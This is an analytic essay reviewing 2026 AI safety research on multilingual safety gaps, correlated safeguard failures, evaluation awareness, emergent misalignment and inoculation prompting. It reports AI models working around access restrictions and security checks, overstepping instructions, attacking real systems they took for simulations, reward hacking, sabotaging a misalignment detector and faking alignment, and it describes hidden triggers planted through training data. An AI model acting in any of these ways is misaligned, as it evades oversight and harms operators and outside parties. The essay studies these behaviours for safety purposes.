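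Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that better training can't solve this problem. A reply alone shows whether it contains instructions for a weapon, but whether deleting a file is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it, and they argue that the text the model reads lacks this information. They want developers to enforce permissions outside the model and give an agent only the access its task requires. The recommendation seems sound, but the argument is too strong. The context often describes at least part of what the user has authorised, and a safety reminder more than doubled GPT-5.2's rate of safe behaviour, so the model could evidently use such information when it was available.

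### From English to other languages

In 2023, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating unsafe requests from English into languages with little online text raised the failure rate of one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. This is an example of mismatched generalisation, because the model could understand and answer requests in these languages but often failed to refuse unsafe ones.

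Recent studies report much smaller gaps between languages, and some find models that are safer outside English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared English and Korean versions of requests about weapons, terrorism and other serious crimes, and found that models were generally more cautious in Korean. When the requests were plainly worded, this difference shrank for the closed models, while the open models were more cautious in English.

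Which languages get the least safe replies also depends on the developer. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million replies in ten languages from 61 model configurations, many of them the same model at different sampling settings. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations were least safe in English. Sixteen of those 22 were versions of Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. A likely reason is that Grok's safeguards were weak in English. Confusion doesn't explain the difference, because Grok usually understood the Bengali requests.

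Poor comprehension distorts some other results. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Aya 101, an older model, looked much safer in Yoruba than in English, mainly because it understood little Yoruba. GPT-4o mini, also an older model, was more vulnerable in Yoruba, with a vulnerability score of 0.41 compared with 0.18 in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash was almost equally vulnerable in both languages.

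Smaller and open models still have a noticeable safety gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English requests but 35 unsafe replies to 375 translated ones, or 9.3%. An English-only test of that size would have missed the problem. For models that respond to speech, *RedVox* (2026) reports unsafe rates of 5.1% in English and 10.0% in other languages, with open models accounting for most of the difference. One of them, Voxtral, reached 28% in Spanish and French. Both languages have plenty of text online, so a general shortage of data can't fully explain the gap, but too little safety training in those languages, or in speech, could.

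The Assistant Axis, the internal direction that separates a model's assistant character from other roles, may help explain why safety training fails to carry over to new conditions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compares Qwen3-32B's axis across 31 languages using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili and was generally lower for languages with less text online. Noise doesn't explain the low Swahili result, since two separate measurements of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.89.

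Chinese was an exception. Its axis was fairly unlike the English one (0.62), even though Chinese text is abundant and a Chinese company developed the model. This suggests that the content of the training matters as well as the amount. It's unclear how much any of this affects safety. Pushing the model away from its assistant character along a language's own axis, instead of the English one, raised the rate of harmful replies by only 2.1 percentage points.

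### A model that worked for longer than its tests

Task length can also differ between testing and use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When the company gave some of its staff limited, monitored access, the model behaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured.

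In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results to a public website, and the model followed those. It spent about an hour working around restrictions that were supposed to block outside access, whereas earlier models had given up when they met these restrictions. It then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

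In another incident, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, then tried to get them. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check. It openly explained what it was doing, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

These incidents involve more than one kind of failure. The contest gave the model conflicting instructions, a case of competing objectives that could also happen in a short task, but the conflict became dangerous because the model persisted. A test that ends after a few minutes can't show what a model will do after an hour of failed attempts, and a model that gives up easily will pass it. OpenAI also points out that its controls mostly checked one action at a time, while a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

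OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, which fits the earlier evidence that instructions lose influence as the context grows. It then trained the model specifically to retain them. It also added a monitor that checks the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed what happened, and it gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

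OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no further serious attempts to get around safeguards.

The new tests probably helped, since OpenAI says better scores on them went along with safer behaviour in use. But replaying known incidents only shows how well the safeguards handle those incidents, and the original problem was behaviour nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself, and one of the misses it rated as low-severity was the model trying, without a good reason, to enter other employees' computing environments. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests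 can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should start with limited access, watch closely and be ready to stop.

### When the model beneath a filter changes

A safeguard can also stop working because the developer has updated another part of the system. Some filters read a text's embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text, and learn which regions of the space of possible embeddings contain harmful material. If the developer replaces the language model and keeps the filter, the same sentence may get different numbers and fall in the wrong region.

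In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a simple toxicity filter with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained the filter on embeddings from small Qwen models, then altered the embeddings to simulate new conditions, without changing the filter. They measured its ROC-AUC, the probability that it rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The score fell from 85% to 50% after what the researchers describe as a shift of about one degree. The filter's average confidence dropped by only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence, so a developer who monitored confidence alone might not have noticed the failure.

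The shift was artificial, however, and probably not small. In the main version, the researchers added random noise to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. At the stated noise level of 0.02 per number, the noise has a total length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. Added to an embedding of length one, it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees rather than one degree.

Random noise also differs from a real update because it scrambles each comment separately and destroys information. A real update changes all embeddings according to one new function, so a developer can usually recover by retraining the filter. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far embeddings move in real updates. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often filters break. Its practical advice still holds, because a filter that depends on a model's internal numbers isn't guaranteed to work with a different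 model, and rechecking it on labelled examples after each update takes little effort. Filters that read plain text avoid this problem, though a new model may still phrase harmful replies in ways missing from the filters' training data.

### Why safeguards can fail together

Developers usually respond to imperfect safeguards by using several at once. If one filter misses 1% of harmful requests and a second filter also misses 1%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 0.01% get past both. The correct calculation is

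P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The last term equals 1% only if the filters fail independently. If the same inputs defeat both, it is 100%.

| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Harmful requests that pass both | Out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100% (same inputs defeat both) | 1% | 10,000 |

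Even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit. In the middle row, the second filter still catches nine out of ten requests that the first one missed, but ten times as many get through as the number calculated by simple multiplication.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten cases if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. By their assessment, the methods that are cheapest to use today, including training on human feedback and training on AI feedback, share almost all of their weaknesses. They also judge that six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous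 way. These judgments are theoretical rather than measured, and the comparison left out filters and monitoring.

Distribution shift can make different safeguards fail at the same time. An uncommon language can weaken both a model's refusals and a filter that learned mostly from English. Newer filters cover many more languages (one covers 119), but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated from English, so they may miss the same local expressions as the model. A developer who tests each safeguard separately on English requests would see two good scores and miss the overlap. To find it, the developer has to run both on the same unfamiliar inputs and count how often they fail together.

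Combining safeguards that work in different ways helps. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a program outside the model that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed private data from what the tools returned. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but under neutral instructions the share of runs that leaked private information fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7. The program applied fixed rules to tool calls and data, so it didn't depend on the model's safety training carrying over.

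Even independent safeguards offer less protection against an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past all of them, 100 independent attempts give the agent a 63% chance of at least one success. A monitor that follows the whole session can stop the agent after the first few failures, before that chance rises above a few percent.

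## Do models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how safely it behaves in real use.

A model may be able to identify a test when someone asks, and it may mention the test unprompted while it reasons. Neither makes the result misleading unless the model also acts differently. Suppose it fails at rate f in situations it takes for real use and at rate g in situations it takes for tests, and it recognises a share a of the tests. The measured failure rate is then

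(1 − a)f + ag,

which is lower than f by a(f − g). If f is 10%, g is 2% and the model recognises every test, the measured rate is 2%. If it recognises a quarter of them, the measured rate is 8%. If f and g are equal, recognition does no harm however common it is. Researchers know more about a than about f − g.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

The most detailed measurements are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues that describes OpenAI's method of replaying past user conversations. They collected GPT-5.2's replies in real ChatGPT conversations, in replayed ones and in six groups of traditional tests. They then had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full record and classify it as real use or a test.

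Monitors also checked the written reasoning behind the replies. One looked for explicit statements that somebody was evaluating the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader might want.

| Where the conversation came from | Labelled a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
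|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
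| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector's reasoning suggested that it achieved the near-perfect scores in the first column mostly by relying on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to create a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Stated awareness is much rarer for several reasons. The detector was asked directly and had the complete record, while the model doing the task had no particular reason to raise the subject. The monitor also counted only statements about alignment tests, so it would not count a model's remark that a mathematics exam was an exam. Finally, a model's written reasoning doesn't include everything that affects its answer.

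Neither column gives the value of a, which is how often recognition was active while the model decided what to do. That value probably lies between the two figures, so it is between 27% and 100% for the scheming tests and between 1% and 100% for the reward-hacking tests. The second range is too wide to be a useful estimate.

Replayed conversations look much better on all three measures, but GPT-5.2 was replaying conversations it had itself taken part in. Before a release, the new model reads a conversation that an older model helped to write, and the older model's style could be a clue that this is a test.

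### Awareness inside the model

Models may recognise a test without saying so, so some researchers look for signs of recognition in the activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", and averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction. At each model's best layer, this direction separated real user prompts from prompts in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance.

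The models rarely said they were being tested. A judge found no stated awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The activation direction also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention testing, and for four of the six models its best correlation was no higher than a random direction's. The models may recognise tests without saying so. The direction may also partly reflect differences in subject and style between the honesty test and ordinary chat. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations toward the test end of the direction, models mentioned tests more often, so it is connected with awareness in some way. They didn't measure whether the models also behaved more safely.

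Stated awareness also depends on the prompt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no stated awareness in most open models placed in scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misbehaving. Awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

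The trend among commercial models is less reassuring. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable.

Counting how often models mention being tested will miss some cases where they recognize a test without saying so. Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* proposes using logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. Logits could show that a model came close to mentioning a test even when it didn't, but they may still miss recognition in a model with no tendency to mention tests.

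Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an analysis using a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, a user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept pointing them toward friends and a therapist. The translated activations described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. In other cases, the translations indicated that the model had recognised a test of whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway.

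The last kind of case suggests that a model which spots a test won't always try to pass it. But Anthropic mostly applied the tool to an early version of the model and to conversations already flagged as concerning, so the cases don't show how common either pattern is. The tool can also produce false descriptions.

### Changing the belief

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test also refused more often. Awareness of the test may not have caused the refusals, because a crudely harmful request might both look like a test and be easy to refuse. A better experiment would change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the request the same.

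According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic found internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When the company suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar result for a later model, where suppressing representations of evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model.

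These results are evidence that f is higher than g for some behaviours, but they may overstate the difference. A feature that responds to suspicious content could help a model detect both tests and suspicious users. Suppressing that feature might then make the model more cooperative with misuse even if detecting tests had no effect on its behaviour.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed effect sizes for two open models, measured by how often each showed a bias toward its own preservation.

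| Model | No intervention | Awareness suppressed | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | Nearly unchanged | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

Strengthening Nemotron's awareness of being tested lowered the rate by 17 percentage points, so this awareness can affect behavior. Suppressing it made almost no difference. The suppression result is more relevant to whether an existing test is misleading, because it estimates what the model would have done without the awareness it actually had. However, Nemotron used words associated with awareness in only 0.8% of its unmodified runs, so there may have been little to suppress.

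Qwen's rate fell whichever way the researchers steered its activations. A change of belief doesn't easily explain this drop, which may just be noise or a side effect of disturbing the activations. The researchers urge caution because this model's results varied so much.

Telling a model that it is not being tested is simpler than editing its activations, and may work better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model deliberately trained to produce a particular marker in tests. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset. Editing activations had a weaker effect. Saying that the model was in deployment was also much less effective than saying the scenario was not an evaluation, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. Testers who want to remove awareness therefore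 have to choose their wording carefully. A model trained to show one clear response may also be easier to influence than one that developed such behavior without being deliberately trained to.

### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access and were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

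In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning regularly included the claim that the internet was simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The September assessment describes biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

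The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the system as real for only 1% of its actions.

Some of that gap has an innocent explanation, since the copies got a direct question and hadn't read instructions saying that everything was simulated. As with GPT-5.2, asking a model to classify something produces far more recognition than waiting for it to bring the matter up. But in 72% of cases, Mythos 5 did bring up the evidence in its reasoning and described it as part of the simulation. It even treated real outsiders' reactions as scripted events.

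The bias grew after the model committed to a harmful plan. Around that point, when researchers paused the record and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged the possibility up to about 88% of the time. Within 200 actions, that figure dropped to roughly 15%, and it later fell close to zero.

Anthropic then edited the evidence and let the model continue. At one decision point, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replies saying that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45%. Adding a line that said explicitly that the system was live and not a replica stopped the model from continuing by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. The model's stated belief evidently didn't drive its behaviour in the first experiment, which is a reason for caution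 in any study that uses such statements to measure belief.

Belief about being tested had a much larger effect on an unreleased research model involved in another incident. Near the end of the original record, the model recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. It backed off every time when researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, and never when the sentence said that the internet was simulated. This is the largest causal effect of test belief in any of these studies, but it comes from one moment in one record. Writing the conclusion into a model's reasoning is also a stronger intervention than giving it evidence, and even a neutral sentence raised the rate to 14%.

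Claude Opus 4.7's decision to continue depended mainly on whether it believed it had permission. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it continued (69% before, 67% after). A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator lowered it to zero.

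These models treated a supposed simulation as permission to do harm, so here g is higher than f, and a recognised test can make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every one of those runs, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, which this time was correct. The rates may therefore overstate how often the models would take such actions on systems they recognised as real. But the rates can't be dismissed for that reason, because the original incidents happened when a model wrongly treated real systems as fake.

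Anthropic found no single cause, but it suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulated. The assumption also made another safeguard less effective. A monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had the model's reasoning, but about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions.

### How much of the gap this explains

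Evaluation awareness probably explains little of the safety failures in ordinary chat. GPT-4o can't have hidden its sycophancy from a sycophancy test, because OpenAI didn't have one. Safeguards also weakened over long conversations within the same experiment, which evaluation awareness could explain only if the model became less aware of the test as the conversation grew. Some failures are too rare for a test to catch, whether or not the model recognises the test.

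OpenAI's own tests give similar evidence. One test set was built from real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, and OpenAI says recognisability isn't a problem for tests drawn from real traffic. But when the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially, this set predicted the direction of the change little better than chance. Its prompts were unrepresentative because OpenAI had chosen them for being difficult. Replayed conversations did better, but they are both more representative and harder to recognise, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from models being less aware that they were being tested.

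The share could be much larger in alignment tests of agents. Those tests have the highest rates of stated awareness and metagaming, and they often depend on an artificial temptation. Suppressing awareness also made some Claude models behave worse. Nobody has yet measured the share for a deployed model. That would require giving the model the same tasks in realistic forms and in forms recognisable as tests, separately changing its belief about whether it is being tested, and comparing the results with its behaviour in use.

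Until then, developers can reduce the distortion by making tests harder to recognise, or by training models to behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test. Penalising a model for mentioning tests would be a mistake, because it would make the awareness harder to detect without necessarily changing how often the model recognises a test or how it then behaves.

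## Can a fix hide a failure instead of removing it?

Penalising a model for mentioning tests isn't the only fix that can hide a problem. A developer can train a misbehaving model on better examples and see the bad answers disappear from the tests, only for them to come back when a prompt resembles the examples that caused them. Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. (Whether "emergent" is the right word is a separate dispute.)

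### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), the model told a bored user to try expired medications, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

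How often this happened depended on the questions. The best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked those eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the rate rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

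Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests, and the other from the same insecure code in examples where users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code doesn't cause the effect by itself. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples harms people who trusted it.

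The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure and on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly worse after the insecure code in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) also reports the effect in two very large Qwen models. But there is probably no firm minimum size. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports many harmful answers from models with 27 to 32 billion parameters trained on the same kind of code.

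### A general persona

The leading explanation is that the training shifts a general persona inside the model. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active helps the model predict insecure code, because such a character would write it. But the same character also gives dangerous advice about medicine and money, so the bad behaviour spreads. This shift is already present when a conversation starts, unlike persona drift, which happens during one.

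In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after training on bad examples, then strengthened each of the 1,000 that had increased most to see what it did. The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models.

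In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

These interventions are good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model takes on one evil character everywhere. Li and colleagues found that a misaligned model behaved worst on prompts that resembled its training examples, as measured by the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance from the training examples and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Models that were simply instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern.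 Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

The correlation is probably weaker for single prompts, since Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of prompts and reported the best layer of each model. Still, both accounts can be right if training strengthens a malicious character mostly in situations that resemble the bad examples. A fix could then remove the character from ordinary conversation but leave it in place elsewhere.

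Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on good health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. The researchers suggest that good examples from an unrelated field may mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading, without fully undoing the original training.

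### Learning to cheat

Anthropic found a similar effect in training closer to the way developers build commercial models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the program before any check had run, because this reward hacking earned a high reward.

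The model also started doing things that nobody had rewarded. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

Anthropic then gave the model safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent. Safety training often carries over poorly from chat to action, but here it also stopped chat tests from revealing that something was wrong with the model, as they would have done before the training.

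Preventing the cheating worked better, and so did more varied safety training. The most surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, whereas strict warnings against cheating made the misalignment worse. Permission probably helps because a model rewarded for cheating against its instructions learns to be disobedient and deceptive as well as to cheat. Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in training Claude.

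Attempts to reproduce these results have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat fairly reliably but did not consistently become misaligned, and the highest misalignment scores came mostly from one test in which the model could frame a human colleague. They also saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, perhaps because there was little misalignment to reduce. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with faulty tests and found both that cheating led to broader misalignment and that inoculation prompting reduced it.

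Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described cheating favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents. A developer who checked the fix by asking the model about cheating would have concluded that it worked.

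### Poisoned fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common fixes remove emergent misalignment or hide it. They call harmful behaviour "conditional misalignment" when it appears only if the input contains certain cues, so ordinary tests miss it.

In their simplest experiment, they generated harmless recipes for dishes without fish, and recipes for fish and seafood dishes that each included a poisonous ingredient. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. This imitates a common situation in which a few bad examples get into a large, mostly good dataset.

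In this data, fish predicts poison perfectly. A model can therefore fit every example by staying harmless in general and turning harmful when fish comes up. To test for this, the researchers wrote a second version of each of the eight standard questions, adding a reference to fish or the sea, and collected 100 answers to every version. These are three of the results for GPT-4o with 20% poisonous recipes.

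| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (on a fishing trip) |
| Choosing historical figures for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% (at a seafood dinner) |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe, yet the mention of fish or the sea brought out the same broad misbehaviour that insecure code had caused. A model that had learned only to poison fish dishes would have answered all the questions normally. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

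With 100 answers per question, each of these rates reflects only a handful of bad answers, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The difference for the dinner party could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that the fish versions did worse on average in both models and at all three mixtures. The separation was also less clean than the paper's main text suggests. The main text reports a rate of zero for ordinary questions at every mixture, but the appendix shows some misaligned answers to them, mostly from GPT-4.1.

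### Diluting the bad examples

The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. They asked the eight questions normally, then again with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The requested format is harmless and had no such effect on the original model, but it resembles the insecure-code examples.

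| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, coding format | GPT-4.1, ordinary | GPT-4.1, coding format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good chat looked almost perfectly safe on ordinary questions. For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly changed the rate of misaligned answers to questions in a coding format, and some misalignment remained even at 5%.

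The researchers suggest that a model can fit its training data by changing its behaviour either everywhere or only where certain cues appear. Training on good chat examples penalises bad behaviour in chat, so it removes the general change. But those examples contain no coding templates, so they do little to change behaviour in that format.

The amount of harm would depend on how often the cue appears in use. In a general chatbot where one prompt in 1,000 had the cue, GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code would fail at most about 0.4% of the time. In a coding product where half the prompts had it, the same model would fail about one time in eight. An ordinary test would give the same reassuring result for both products.

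### Training on good data afterwards

A developer who discovers emergent misalignment will probably respond with more safety training. Dubiński and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After training on all 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding format, the rate was about ten times higher, though still low at 0.41%.

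That result is a good argument for the fix. The researchers drew 800 answers from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten bad answers, compared with roughly one on the ordinary test. The later training removed most of the problem and hid a small remainder. Agent tests at Anthropic suggest that the fix may work less well against behaviour learned through long reinforcement learning.

### When permission becomes a trigger

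In inoculation prompting, developers train the model with an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instructions that bring out the bad behaviour most strongly before training also give the best protection.

The model may learn to misbehave whenever it sees the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, had already found that their treated models misbehaved when told that they were evil, and to some degree when told that they wrote insecure code. An operator who tells a model to be evil is asking for misbehavior, so Dubiński and colleagues tested harmless instructions. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The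 treated models behaved well without a system prompt, but gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code didn't react this way.

In another experiment, the training data included 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time. Repeating the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters often made them answer "Hitler" too, presumably because they reacted more to the familiar words than to their meaning. A different inoculation prompt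 worked much better and failed only with very similar wording, so the result depends heavily on the choice of words.

The control condition from 2025 now also appears to produce some misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching still behaved well on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

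### What the fixes still achieve

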